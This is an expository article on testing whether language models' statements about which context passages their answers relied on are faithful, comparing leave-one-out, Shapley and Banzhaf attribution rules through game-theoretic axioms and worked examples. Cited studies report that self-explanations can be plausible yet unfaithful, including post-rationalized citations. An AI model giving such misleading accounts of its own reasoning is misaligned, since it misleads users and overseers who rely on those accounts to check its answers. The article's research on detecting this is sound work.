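# Attribution axioms as a ground truth for the faithfulness of self-explanations: leave-one-out, Shapley and Banzhaf

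## Checking a model's account of its answer against its behaviour

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT, often answer questions from text that a user or a search engine has supplied, such as news articles, a contract or a patient's notes. This text is the model's context. A user can ask the model which parts of the context its answer relied on. Researchers check the model's reply by removing parts of the context, measuring how the answer changes, and using those changes to give each part a score. Leave-one-out, Shapley and Banzhaf are three rules for calculating the scores, and they can pick out different parts as the most important. A model's account of its own answer may therefore pass the check under one rule and fail it under another.

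Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, call a model's justification of its own output a self-explanation. Here the term means only a model's statement of which segments of the context its answer depended on. A segment is a document, passage or sentence that an experimenter can keep or remove.

Many search assistants put a citation after each claim. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) had models end each answer with a line that begins "RELIED ON", followed by the supplied information the answer depended on or "none". A user could also ask for a ranking of the segments, or for a split of the credit in percentages. A percentage split contains more claims than a list, so more of it can be wrong.

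### Support and cause

Suppose a model answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites a document containing that sentence. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) uses this case to show that a model can reach the same output in two ways. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, fetches documents and places them in the model's context.) The document supports the answer either way, but the model may not have taken the answer from it. The model may instead have known the answer from training and then found a document that agrees, which the paper calls post-rationalization.

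Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, named the two relations corroborative and contributive attribution. Corroborative attribution links a statement to a source that backs it, for instance by containing it word for word or by entailing it. Contributive attribution links a statement to a source that influenced the model. Corroborative sources do not depend on the model, because the same sources would back the same sentence if another model had written it. Worledge and colleagues had training data in mind for contributive attribution, which compares the model with one trained without the source. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *CONTEXTCITE*, applied the idea to the context, where the comparison takes far less compute because an experimenter only has to delete a segment and run the same model again.

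They also describe the opposite case, in which part of the context contributes to a statement without supporting it. A model misreads a fact in its context and writes something false. A corroborative search may find nothing, because nothing in the context supports the false statement. A contributive search finds the misread fact, which a user would need to correct the error.

A self-explanation here is a contributive claim, meaning a claim about what caused the answer. Wallat and colleagues use a slightly different standard, under which a faithful citation must both support the statement and have had a causal effect on it. By their definition, a model cannot faithfully cite a passage it misread. Here, an accurate self-explanation names the misread passage if it caused the answer, whether or not it supports that answer.

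### Plausible and faithful

A self-explanation can also convince people without being true. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to humans, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning behind the model's output. A self-explanation that cites segments is faithful if those are the segments the answer depended on. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) says that an explanation should mention a factor if and only if that factor influences the decision. A model that cites every segment therefore fails if some of those segments made no difference to the answer, even though it leaves nothing out.

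A self-explanation may be plausible without being faithful. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) traces the plausibility of self-explanations to training on human text and human feedback, both of which favour output that reads like good reasoning. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) adds that a model produces its explanation by the same process as its answer, with no access to information about how the answer came about, and that asking for an explanation may itself alter the decision. Even so, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that self-explanations help an observer predict what a model will do, although between 5 and 15 per cent of them are highly misleading.

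An explanation's usefulness to people doesn't show that it is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words and would do better at their task, even though every highlight would misrepresent what the model relied on.

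### Removal in place of ground truth

Researchers cannot test a self-explanation by comparing it with a list of the segments the model really used, because no such list exists. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot write one, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Labels that mark the passage containing the correct answer do not help, because they record what the model should have used, and a model's wrong answers need explaining as much as its right ones. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) concludes more generally that researchers cannot directly observe the decision process, so they assess faithfulness through proxies that rest on different assumptions.

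The relevant proxy is removal, since taking away a segment that led to an answer should affect the answer. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) trace this idea to the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill's "method of difference", which looks for causes by comparing cases that differ in a single circumstance. They found that 26 methods of explaining machine-learning models use a version of it. Madsen and colleagues apply the idea to self-explanations. They ask a model which words it needs to classify a text, blank out those words, and ask it to classify the text again in a fresh session. If the model still can, the explanation was wrong.

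Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that tests of this kind suit language models. The same prompt can give different answers on different runs, and deleting even a comma can change an answer. A text with a piece removed may also look odd enough to make the model refuse. Experimenters have to measure this noise. Zhou and colleagues, for example, rerun the model four times without the piece of information they are testing. They count the piece as influential only if the model originally gave the answer it points to and gives that answer in at most one of the four reruns.

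Herrewijnen and colleagues also object that a model may ignore the context and answer from what it learned in training, so that removing the relevant words changes nothing. This objection seems less damaging. If the answer stays the same, an explanation that credits the removed words was mistaken, a reading they themselves allow. However, removal only tests whether the answer depends on a segment, so it can miss other processing inside the model. Zhou and colleagues point out that information can reinforce an answer the model would have given anyway. The model may well have processed that information on its way to the answer, even though removing it would not change the answer.

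### Payoffs and marginal contributions

To score segments by removing them, an experimenter first needs a number for each shortened context. This number, the payoff v(S), measures how strongly the model still gives its original answer when only the segments in the set S are present. The original answer is the same for every S. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, so the experimenter can compute the probability of the original answer under any context, even if the model would now give a different answer.

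A user asks a model when a museum closes on Friday. Segment A of the context reads "The museum closes at 18:00", and segment B reads "On Fridays it stays open two hours longer". With both segments, the model answers "20:00". The table gives invented but realistic numbers for the four possible contexts. The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p); they equal zero at 50 per cent and, unlike probabilities, have no upper or lower limit. The payoff of a context is its log-odds minus those of the empty context, in units of 0.1.

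| Segments present | Probability of "20:00" | Log-odds | Payoff v(S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | about 12% | −2.0 | 0 |
| A | about 8% | −2.5 | −5 |
| B | about 18% | −1.5 | 5 |
| A and B | about 73% | 1.0 | 30 |

The marginal contribution of a segment i to a set S is the change in payoff when i joins S, v(S with i) − v(S). Segment A contributes −5 when added to the empty context, because a model that reads only A leans towards "18:00". It contributes 30 − 5 = 25 when added to B. So A counts against the answer when B is absent and strongly for it when B is present. This is called an interaction, which means that the effect of one segment depends on which others are present.

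If the context has a single segment, there is only one marginal contribution, so there is nothing to combine. With n segments, each has 2<sup>n−1</sup> marginal contributions, one for every subset of the others, and a scoring rule reduces them to one number. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that tests which erase the "important" parts of an input rely on the assumption that the parts contribute independently. If they did, all of a segment's marginal contributions would be equal, and any rule that averages them would return the same score. But segments interact, so their marginal contributions differ and the score depends on the rule.

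The scores that come out are the reference attribution: the numbers against which an experimenter checks the self-explanation, treating them as its ground truth.

### What an axiom is

A scoring rule takes any payoff function and returns one score per segment. An axiom is a condition that the rule must meet on every possible payoff function, including ones that no real model would produce. For instance, the null axiom requires a score of zero for any segment that never changes the payoff, whichever other segments are present. A single counterexample therefore shows that a rule breaks an axiom, but showing that it obeys one requires a proof. Sarpong and Commey (2026) stress in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that such a result is a theorem about the method and so holds on every dataset.

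Many of these conditions come from cooperative game theory, which studies how the members of a group might divide what they earn together. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) argued that methods for explaining neural networks should also satisfy axioms, and showed that most known methods did not satisfy theirs. The field adopted axioms because it had no ground truth for attributions, whose quality is hard to judge empirically (*Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, 2021).

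Using axioms as a ground truth requires someone to choose which ones to adopt, and that choice determines what "faithful" means. Suppose that two segments, P and Q, are copies that state a needed fact, so either one suffices. The payoff is 0 with neither segment and 20 with one or both. Here are two conditions that each sound reasonable.

- A segment gets a score of zero if removing it from the full context changes nothing.
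- The scores add up to the payoff of the full context minus that of the empty one.

The first condition gives P and Q zero each, since removing either one leaves the other copy in place. A self-explanation that names P is then wrong, and "none" is right. The second condition requires the two scores to total 20, so at least one copy must receive credit and "none" is wrong. No rule can meet both conditions, because the scores would have to total both 0 and 20. Further removals will not resolve this conflict, because the example already lists all four payoffs and the two conditions summarise them differently.

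Sarpong and Commey conclude that asking which of two conflicting attributions is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, reach a similar view without starting from axioms. Two of the tests they compare also give conflicting results for P and Q. Sufficiency measures whether the named segments alone preserve the answer, and comprehensiveness measures whether deleting them weakens it. An explanation that names only P gets the best possible mark for sufficiency, since P alone is worth the full 20, but no credit for comprehensiveness, since Q still supports the answer when P is deleted.

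Shanklin and colleagues treat faithfulness as a single requirement that leaves several choices open, and they hold that an explanation's purpose can justify some of those choices over others. That seems right, and it is a much weaker claim than that any choice will do. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes some of these choices part of its definition, which calls an attribution faithful only with respect to a given model, family of interventions and tolerance for error. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) says that a faithfulness test should vary the same inputs and re-score the same quantity that the attribution was about.

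### An example with seven segments

We compare the rules on one invented example. A user asks whether a bridge will be closed on Monday, and the model answers "yes" based on a context of seven segments, S1 to S7. One unit of payoff is again 0.1 of log-odds, and the empty context has a payoff of 0.

| Segments | Content | Added payoff |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | A forecast of strong wind on Monday | 7 whenever it is present |
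| S2, S3, S4 | Three news items, each reporting the council's order to close the bridge | 24 if at least one is present |
| S5, S6 | S5: the bridge closes when the river passes 4 metres. S6: the river will reach 4.3 metres on Monday | 10 if both are present, otherwise 0 |
| S7 | A history of the bridge's paintwork | 0 |

The total payoff is the sum of the payoffs of the four groups, so segments interact only within a group. S1 and S7 satisfy the independence assumption because S1's marginal contribution is always 7 and S7's is always 0. S2, S3 and S4 are copies of one another. Adding S3 to a context that holds only S1 raises the payoff by 24, from 7 to 31, and then adding S2 leaves it unchanged. S5 and S6 are the reverse case, since each adds nothing unless the other is present.

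Seven segments form 128 contexts, and the table determines the payoff of each. The set {S1, S3, S5}, for example, is worth 7 + 24 + 0 = 31. The full context is worth 7 + 24 + 10 = 41, or 4.1 in log-odds. If the model gave "yes" a probability of 10 per cent with no context, the seven segments together would raise it to about 87 per cent.

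## One formula with three weightings, and the axioms that separate them

Leave-one-out, Shapley and Banzhaf scores are weighted averages of the same numbers, the marginal contributions of a segment. For a segment i among n, all three rules compute

φ<sub>i</sub>(v) = Σ w(|S|) · [v(S with i) − v(S)].

Here φ<sub>i</sub>(v) is the score of segment i under the payoff function v, |S| is the number of segments in S, and the sum runs over every subset S of the other segments. The weights w are never negative and add up to 1 over all 2<sup>n−1</sup> subsets. They depend on how many other segments are present and not on which ones. The rules differ only in their weights:

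- Leave-one-out gives a weight of 1 to the set of all the other segments, and 0 to every smaller set.
- Shapley gives each size from 0 to n − 1 a total weight of 1/n and divides it equally among the subsets of that size, so that w(s) = s!(n − 1 − s)!/n!.
- Banzhaf gives every subset the same weight, 1/2<sup>n−1</sup>.

The Shapley weights come from averaging over all orders of the segments. In a random order, segment i is equally likely to take any of the n positions, so the number of segments ahead of it is equally likely to be any number from 0 to n − 1. Given that number, every subset of the other segments of that size is equally likely to be the set ahead of i.

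Liu, Witter and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Banzhaf*, say that people often find Banzhaf values more intuitive for AI applications because every subset counts equally. Middle-sized subsets therefore get more total weight than very small or very large ones, because there are many more of them. With seven segments, the total weight on each size is as follows.

| Other segments present | Number of subsets | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Banzhaf |
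|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 14.3% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 14.3% | 9.4% |
| 2 | 15 | 0 | 14.3% | 23.4% |
| 3 | 20 | 0 | 14.3% | 31.3% |
| 4 | 15 | 0 | 14.3% | 23.4% |
| 5 | 6 | 0 | 14.3% | 9.4% |
| 6 | 1 | 100% | 14.3% | 1.6% |

A Banzhaf value therefore mostly reflects contexts with around half of the segments missing. A Shapley value depends much more on the emptiest and fullest contexts. It gives the empty context twenty times the weight of any single context containing three other segments.

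### Scoring the seven segments

In the bridge example, all 64 marginal contributions of S1, the wind forecast, are 7, so any weighted average of them is 7. The marginal contributions of S7, the history of the paintwork, are all 0, so its score is 0 under every rule.

S2, one of the three copies of the council's order, contributes 24 if S3 and S4 are both absent, and otherwise 0. Leave-one-out removes S2 from the full context, where S3 and S4 are present, so S2 scores 0. The Shapley value averages S2's contribution over all orderings of the segments. S2 comes before the other two copies in a third of them, so its score is 24/3 = 8. The Banzhaf value averages over the 64 subsets of the other segments, 16 of which contain neither S3 nor S4, so the score is 24 × 16/64 = 6. S3 and S4 get the same scores as S2.

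S5, one of the two river segments, contributes 10 if S6 is present and 0 otherwise. S6 is present in the full context, so leave-one-out gives S5 a value of 10. S6 comes before S5 in half of the orders and belongs to half of the subsets, so the Shapley and Banzhaf values of S5 are both 5. S6 gets the same three values.

| Segment | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
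| S2, S3, S4 (each) | 0 | 8 | 6 |
| S5, S6 (each) | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| S7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum over all seven | 27 | 41 | 35 |

Leave-one-out ranks the two river segments highest, Shapley the three copies of the council's order, and Banzhaf the wind forecast. Leave-one-out also gives the council's order the same score as the history of the paintwork. All three columns are calculated correctly from the same payoffs.

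### Six axioms

Game theorists call the segments "players", a payoff function a "game" and a scoring rule a "value". They usually set the payoff of the empty set to zero. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) notes that this loses no generality, because subtracting v(∅), the payoff of the empty context, from every payoff leaves all marginal contributions unchanged. In the axioms below, N is the full context, u and v are any two payoff functions, and i and j are any two segments.

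- Null: if v(S with i) = v(S) for every S without i, then φ<sub>i</sub>(v) = 0. A segment that never changes the payoff gets zero.
- Symmetry: if v(S with i) = v(S with j) for every S that contains neither, then φ<sub>i</sub>(v) = φ<sub>j</sub>(v). Interchangeable segments get equal scores.
- Linearity: φ<sub>i</sub>(αu + βv) = αφ<sub>i</sub>(u) + βφ<sub>i</sub>(v) for all numbers α and β. The scores for a sum of payoffs are the sums of the scores.
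- Strong monotonicity: if u(S with i) − u(S) ≥ v(S with i) − v(S) for every S without i, then φ<sub>i</sub>(u) ≥ φ<sub>i</sub>(v). A segment's score cannot fall if none of its marginal contributions falls.
- Efficiency: Σφ<sub>i</sub>(v) = v(N) − v(∅). The scores add up to the payoff of the full context minus that of the empty one.
- 2-efficiency: φ<sub>i</sub>(v) + φ<sub>j</sub>(v) = φ<sub>ij</sub>(v<sub>ij</sub>), where v<sub>ij</sub> is the payoff function after i and j have merged into one segment ij, which an experimenter keeps or removes whole. The merged segment's score is the sum of the two separate scores.

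Symmetry applies only to segments that affect the payoff equally, so identical wording is not enough. If a model gives more weight to the first of three identical news items than to the others, the payoffs will differ and the axiom will not apply. Linearity is easiest to motivate when the payoff is the log-probability of a long answer, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its successive words. A segment's score for the whole answer is then the sum of its scores for each word. Log-odds do not add up in this way, so linearity is harder to interpret with the payoff used here, though the rules still satisfy it.

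Under strong monotonicity, a segment's score depends only on its own marginal contributions. If those contributions are the same under two payoff functions, the axiom applies in both directions, so the two scores must be equal. Percentage shares violate this requirement. S1's Shapley score is 7 out of a total of 41, or 17 per cent. If the council's order were worth 48 instead of 24, S1 would still contribute 7 to every context, but its share would fall to 7/65, or 11 per cent.

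The next table shows which rule meets which axiom. Its last row is a condition from the earlier example of P and Q, the two copies worth 20 together. Under this condition, a segment gets zero if removing it from the full context changes nothing. This is stricter than the null axiom because it applies even if the segment makes a difference in smaller contexts. The condition has no standard name, so we call it "full-context null".

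| Axiom | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Banzhaf | Proof or counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null | Yes | Yes | Yes | A weighted average of zeros is zero. |
| Symmetry | Yes | Yes | Yes | Interchangeable segments make equal contributions to sets of equal size, and the weights depend only on size. |
| Linearity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Each marginal contribution is linear in the payoffs, so a weighted sum of them is too. |
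| Strong monotonicity | Yes | Yes | Yes | No weight is negative, so raising the contributions cannot lower their average. |
| Efficiency | No | Yes | No | Leave-one-out: P and Q get 0 + 0, not 20. Shapley: in every order the contributions add up to v(N) − v(∅). Banzhaf: S2, S3 and S4 get 6 + 6 + 6, not 24. |
| 2-efficiency | No | No | Yes | Leave-one-out: P and Q get 0 + 0, but 20 once merged. Shapley: S2 and S3 get 8 + 8, but 12 once merged. Banzhaf: proof below. |
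| Full-context null | Yes | No | No | Leave-one-out: the score is exactly the change on removal. Shapley and Banzhaf: P gets 10, though removing it changes nothing. |

Shapley gives 12 to the merged S2 and S3 because the merged segment and S4 are then two copies, which divide the 24 equally.

For Banzhaf's 2-efficiency, take any set S that contains neither i nor j. Segment i can join S or S with j, and segment j can join S or S with i. The four marginal contributions are

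[v(S with i) − v(S)] + [v(S with i and j) − v(S with j)] + [v(S with j) − v(S)] + [v(S with i and j) − v(S with i)].

The terms with only one of the two segments cancel, which leaves 2 · [v(S with i and j) − v(S)], or twice the contribution of the merged segment to S. Merging also reduces the number of segments by one, so the weight on each subset doubles from 1/2<sup>n−1</sup> to 1/2<sup>n−2</sup>. The two factors of 2 match, so the merged segment's score equals the sum of the two separate scores.

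### Why all three rules share a formula

All three rules satisfy the first four axioms in the table, so these axioms cannot distinguish between them, but together they produce the formula the rules share. Linearity makes a segment's score a weighted sum of the payoffs of all the contexts. The null axiom requires v(S with i) and v(S) to have opposite weights, because otherwise a segment that changes nothing could get a nonzero score. The score is therefore a weighted sum of the differences between the two, which are the marginal contributions. Strong monotonicity excludes negative weights, and symmetry makes each weight depend only on the size of S. *Probabilistic values for games* (Weber, 1988) traces in detail how each of Shapley's axioms narrows the set of possible rules.

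Those four axioms don't fix the scale, since a rule that doubles every Banzhaf value would also satisfy them. The dummy axiom, a slightly stronger version of the null axiom, fixes it by requiring that a segment that contributes the same amount c to every set gets a score of c. All three rules satisfy the dummy axiom because each rule's weights add up to 1.

Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1979) described every rule of this kind in *Value Theory without Efficiency*. They dropped efficiency because they considered it a natural demand when players divide something fairly, but less so when describing what each role in a game is worth. They called the remaining rules semivalues. A semivalue is linear and symmetric, gives no negative scores when adding a segment never lowers the payoff, and gives each segment its own payoff when there are no interactions. It also covers contexts of any length, and adding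 an irrelevant segment leaves the other scores unchanged.

We can score segment i by averaging its marginal contribution to random subsets of the other segments. To draw each subset, we choose a number t between 0 and 1 from some probability distribution, then keep each of the other segments independently with probability t. Dubey and colleagues proved that every probability distribution for t gives a semivalue, that every semivalue arises this way, and that different distributions give different semivalues.

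They identify the Shapley value as the case in which t is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Fixing t at 1 keeps every other segment in place, which gives leave-one-out, while fixing it at 1/2 makes every subset of the others equally likely, which gives Banzhaf. Another rule sets t to 0 and scores each segment by what it does alone, so it would give each copy of the council's order the full 24.

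The recipe also shows that the rankings in the bridge example are fragile. If each of the other segments is kept with probability t, S1 scores 7, each river segment scores 10t, and each copy of the council's order scores 24(1 − t)², because a copy counts only when both other copies are removed. S1 comes first when t is between about 0.46 and 0.7. The river segments come first above that range, and the copies come first below it. Banzhaf's t of 0.5 is just inside the range, and lowering it to 0.45 would put the copies first, at 7.26 against S1's 7.

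Shapley and Banzhaf agree on the river segments because the score 10t is linear in t, so its average over all t equals its value at t = 1/2. They disagree on the copies because that score, (1 − t)², is curved. Its average is 1/3, while its value at t = 1/2 is 1/4. The two rules agree whenever segments interact only in pairs.

These results depend heavily on linearity. In *On an Axiomatization of the Banzhaf Value without the Additivity Axiom*, Nowak describes a rule that scores each segment by its smallest marginal contribution. It meets the null, dummy and symmetry axioms as well as strong monotonicity, but it isn't linear, so it isn't a semivalue. In the bridge example it would give S1 its 7 and everything else 0. This score is also defensible, since it credits a segment only with what it contributes in every context.

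### What makes Shapley unique

Lloyd Shapley introduced his value in 1953 in *A Value for n-Person Games*. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value*, his axioms were symmetry, linearity (φ<sub>i</sub>(u + v) = φ<sub>i</sub>(u) + φ<sub>i</sub>(v)) and a version of efficiency, and only one rule satisfies all three. Later authors usually split his efficiency condition into efficiency and the null axiom, which gives the four axioms in *Priority-Aware Shapley Value*.

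The proof uses unanimity games, which are payoff functions that equal 1 if every segment in some set T is present and 0 otherwise. Segments outside T never change the payoff, so the null axiom gives them a score of 0. Segments inside T are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal scores. Efficiency makes those scores add up to 1, so each segment in T gets 1/|T|. Every payoff function can be written in exactly one way as a sum of multiples of unanimity games, so linearity determines the scores for all the others.

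In the museum example, the payoffs are −5 for segment A alone, 5 for B alone and 30 for both. They can be written as a sum of three terms: −5 whenever A is present, 5 whenever B is present, and another 30 when both are. Each segment's score is its own term plus half of the joint 30, so A scores −5 + 15 = 10 and B scores 5 + 15 = 20.

The three rules give different scores in unanimity games. If an answer needs all k segments, so that the payoff is 1 when they are all present and 0 otherwise, leave-one-out gives each segment 1, Shapley gives 1/k, and Banzhaf gives 1/2<sup>k−1</sup>. With five such segments, the scores add up to 5 under leave-one-out, 1 under Shapley and 5/16 under Banzhaf.

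Linearity may be the least obvious of Shapley's axioms, and it is unnecessary. Young, in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value without Linearity*, replaced both linearity and the dummy axiom with monotonicity. He proved in a 1985 paper that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and strong monotonicity. According to *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* (2023), Young noted that strong monotonicity can be weakened to the condition that a segment with the same marginal contributions under two payoff functions gets the same score under both. Game theorists call this condition marginality, and percentage shares violate it.

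It is not obvious how such a weak-looking condition can determine every score. *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value* (Pintér, 2008) gives a new proof with a three-player example. Here the players are called segments X, Y and Z, and an experimenter wants the score of Y under the payoffs in the first column of numbers.

| Segments present | Original payoffs | First change | Second change |
|---|---|---|---|
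| Any one alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X and Y | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| X and Z | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Y and Z | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| All three | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The first change makes X and Y interchangeable without altering any of Y's marginal contributions. The second change then makes all three segments interchangeable without altering any of Z's. The argument works backwards from the last column, where symmetry and efficiency give each segment a score of 1. Marginality gives Z the same score in the middle column. The total there is 4, so X and Y, being interchangeable, split the remaining 3 equally and score 1.5 each. Marginality then gives Y a score of 1.5 under the original payoffs, which is its Shapley value. Pintér proves that such a chain exists for every payoff function and every segment.

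In both theorems, efficiency is the only axiom that leave-one-out and Banzhaf can fail, because they satisfy symmetry, linearity, the null axiom and strong monotonicity. Dubey and colleagues state the more general result that the Shapley value is the only efficient semivalue.

Their recipe gives a quick proof. Suppose an answer needs all of k + 1 segments, and the payoff is 1 when they are all present and 0 otherwise. Each segment contributes 1 if the other k are kept, which happens with probability t<sup>k</sup>, so its score is the average of t<sup>k</sup>. Efficiency requires the k + 1 equal scores to add up to 1, so the average of t<sup>k</sup> must be 1/(k + 1) for every k. Only the uniform distribution between 0 and 1 has those averages. No uniqueness theorem can establish whether an attribution should be efficient.

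### What makes Banzhaf unique

John Banzhaf proposed his value in 1965 to measure the power of voters, and Guillermo Owen later extended it to payoffs of any kind. It had no characterisation as clean as Shapley's until Lehrer's *An axiomatization of the Banzhaf value* (1988), which combines three standard axioms that hold for all semivalues with the condition that a merged pair never scores lower than the sum of its two separate scores. Shapley fails this condition on S2 and S3, whose total score drops from 16 to 12 when they merge, and leave-one-out fails it on S5 and S6, whose total drops from 20 to 10.

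Casajus (2010), in *Amalgamating players, symmetry, and the Banzhaf value*, shows that Lehrer's inequality implies the 2-efficiency equation for any additive rule. Lehrer's condition says that merging never lowers a joint score, under v or under −v. Because an additive rule gives −v the opposite scores to v, merging also never raises a joint score under v, so the score stays the same. This argument uses payoff functions with their signs reversed, which would be odd for a business partnership but is natural for text, where a segment can count against an answer.

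Nowak then proved a counterpart to Young's theorem: the Banzhaf value is the only rule that satisfies 2-efficiency, symmetry, the dummy axiom and marginality, without assuming linearity. Casajus found that the dummy axiom and 2-efficiency are enough, and that symmetry and marginality follow from them. Both axioms are necessary, since a rule that gives every segment zero satisfies 2-efficiency but not the dummy axiom, and the Shapley value satisfies the dummy axiom but not 2-efficiency.

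Within the family of semivalues, the proof needs only two small examples. If an answer needs two segments and has a payoff of 1, each segment scores the average of t. Merging them leaves a single segment worth 1, so by 2-efficiency the two scores sum to 1 and the average of t is 1/2. If an answer needs three segments, each scores the average of t². Merging two of them gives the two-segment case, where the merged segment scores 1/2, so the average of t² is 1/4. This equals the square of the average of t, which is possible only if t does not vary. So t is always 1/2, and the rule is Banzhaf. A simple regression on the payoffs also reproduces the values, which is another distinguishing property, but the axioms do not rely on it.

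These theorems hold for rules that cover every possible payoff function, and a narrower range can weaken them. Pintér notes that Shapley's axioms still single out his value if adding a segment never lowers the payoff, but not if adding a segment always raises it. Casajus similarly reports that the dummy axiom and 2-efficiency are not enough when payoffs can only be 0 or 1, which an experimenter might use to record whether the model's answer stayed the same. Adding marginality restores the result.

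### What makes leave-one-out unique

Of the six axioms, leave-one-out satisfies the four that all three rules satisfy and fails the other two, efficiency and 2-efficiency. The list makes leave-one-out look like a Shapley or Banzhaf value with something missing, which is a little unfair, because the list comes from a literature about other rules.

Leave-one-out is the only semivalue that meets the full-context null condition. The example of P and Q shows why. Under the recipe for semivalues, P contributes 20 if Q has been removed, which happens with probability 1 − t, so P's score is 20 times the average of 1 − t. Removing P from the full context changes nothing, so the condition requires this score to be zero. Since t never exceeds 1, the average of 1 − t can be zero only if t always equals 1, which gives leave-one-out.

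Among semivalues, only Shapley satisfies efficiency, only Banzhaf satisfies 2-efficiency, and only leave-one-out satisfies full-context null, so no semivalue satisfies more than one of these conditions.

### Contexts with one or two removable segments

The three rules agree if the context has only one removable segment. The only subset of the other segments is then the empty set, which has a weight of 1 under each rule because the weights add up to 1. The score is therefore v({i}) − v(∅). With a single segment, any rule outside the family that satisfies either efficiency or the dummy axiom must also give this score.

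The experimenter chooses which segments are removable. Suppose only segment A is removable, and segment B, the museum's Friday rule, is a fixed part of the prompt. All three weightings then give A a score of 30 − 5 = 25. If both segments are removable, leave-one-out still gives A 25, but the Shapley and Banzhaf values fall to 10, the average of −5 and 25. Leave-one-out is equivalent to running a separate experiment for each segment, in which only that segment is removable.

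With two removable segments, Shapley and Banzhaf give the same scores, since both put a weight of 1/2 on the empty set and 1/2 on the other segment. All three rules can differ only when there are at least three segments. The three copies of the council's order alone would be enough to separate them, since each copy would score 0 under leave-one-out, 8 under Shapley and 6 under Banzhaf.

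## Leave-one-out scores and the problem of repeated evidence

In the bridge example, each segment has 64 marginal contributions, and leave-one-out uses only the one to the full context. The main argument for this choice is that the model answered from the full context. Each of the other 63 compares two contexts that the user never supplied. Someone who wants to know why the model said "yes" may not care what the wind forecast would have added if the model had seen nothing else.

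A leave-one-out score is also easy to understand because it measures how much weaker the answer would be without the segment. In *AttriBoT*, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) consider this perhaps the simplest and most interpretable notion of a source's importance.

Leave-one-out scores also take little computation. With n segments, they need n + 1 runs of the model, one with the full context and one for each removal. The bridge example takes 8 runs, compared with 128 for the full set of payoffs. Liu and colleagues reduce the computation further with several shortcuts. They reuse the computation for the text before the removed segment, which in theory saves about half the work. They also use a smaller model in place of a larger one. Scores from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.94 with scores from the 70-billion version. Finally, they score whole paragraphs first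 and then score only the sentences in the highest-scoring paragraphs. Together, these shortcuts made the calculation more than 300 times faster, with some loss of accuracy. Scoring the context then took about a thirtieth of the time the model needed to write its answer.

### Fewer model calls than segments

One run per segment is still a lot if the segments are single words in a very long context. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, prove that the number of runs need not grow with the length of the context. Their algorithm estimates all the leave-one-out values at once, with an error proportional to a chosen number ε, using on the order of √log(1/ε)/ε model calls. They also prove that no algorithm with the same kind of access to the model can improve on this number by more than a constant factor.

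The algorithm gives each segment i a number w<sub>i</sub>, which is 0 if the segment is present and 1 if it is deleted. Values in between reduce the model's attention to the segment. The payoff is then a smooth function of these numbers, which the algorithm expands as a Taylor series around the full context. One forward and one backward pass through the network give the constant and linear terms exactly, for every segment. To estimate the higher terms, the algorithm differentiates further along random directions that change all the numbers together, so each call yields information about every segment. Finally, it computes a few values directly, for the segments whose estimates look least reliable.

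The error bound depends on an assumption called stability. Write T<sub>r</sub> for the array of all degree-r coefficients in the Taylor series, and ‖T<sub>r</sub>‖ for the square root of the sum of their squares. A payoff is stable if

‖T<sub>r</sub>‖ ≤ α(B)/B<sup>r</sup> for every B > 0 and every r ≥ 1,

where α(B) does not grow with the number of segments. The guarantee uses B = 4 and bounds the error by ε · α(4). Roughly, each further degree of interaction has to matter at most a quarter as much as the last. Because the norm adds up over all segments, a context in which thousands of segments each have a large effect would need a larger α, and the bound would loosen.

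Little evidence exists yet on whether real models satisfy this. Liaw and colleagues tested one prompt with twelve passages on Llama-3.2-1B, a small model. They directly scored the passage that contained the answer, and for the other eleven the estimated norms fell over the first four degrees. The method also needs derivatives through the model, so someone who can only send prompts to a company's server cannot use it. The constants in the proof are large enough that ε = 1/16 and a 99 per cent chance of success require about 19,500 calls, so the guarantee saves work only for contexts with more removable units than that. Still, the theorem removes the main practical objection to leave-one-out in principle. It does not change the scores themselves, so a perfect estimate of S2's score in the bridge example is still 0.

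### Copies that all score zero

The three news items about the council's order, S2, S3 and S4, each score 0, although together they are worth 24. If the context had contained only one of them, that item would have scored 24. With a second report of the same order, both would score 0, although the model's output would depend on the order as much as before.

Each zero is correct for a single deletion. Removing S2 alone, for example, does not change the payoff. But a user who shortens the context by deleting every segment that scores 0 will delete S2, S3, S4 and S7 together, and the payoff will fall by 24.

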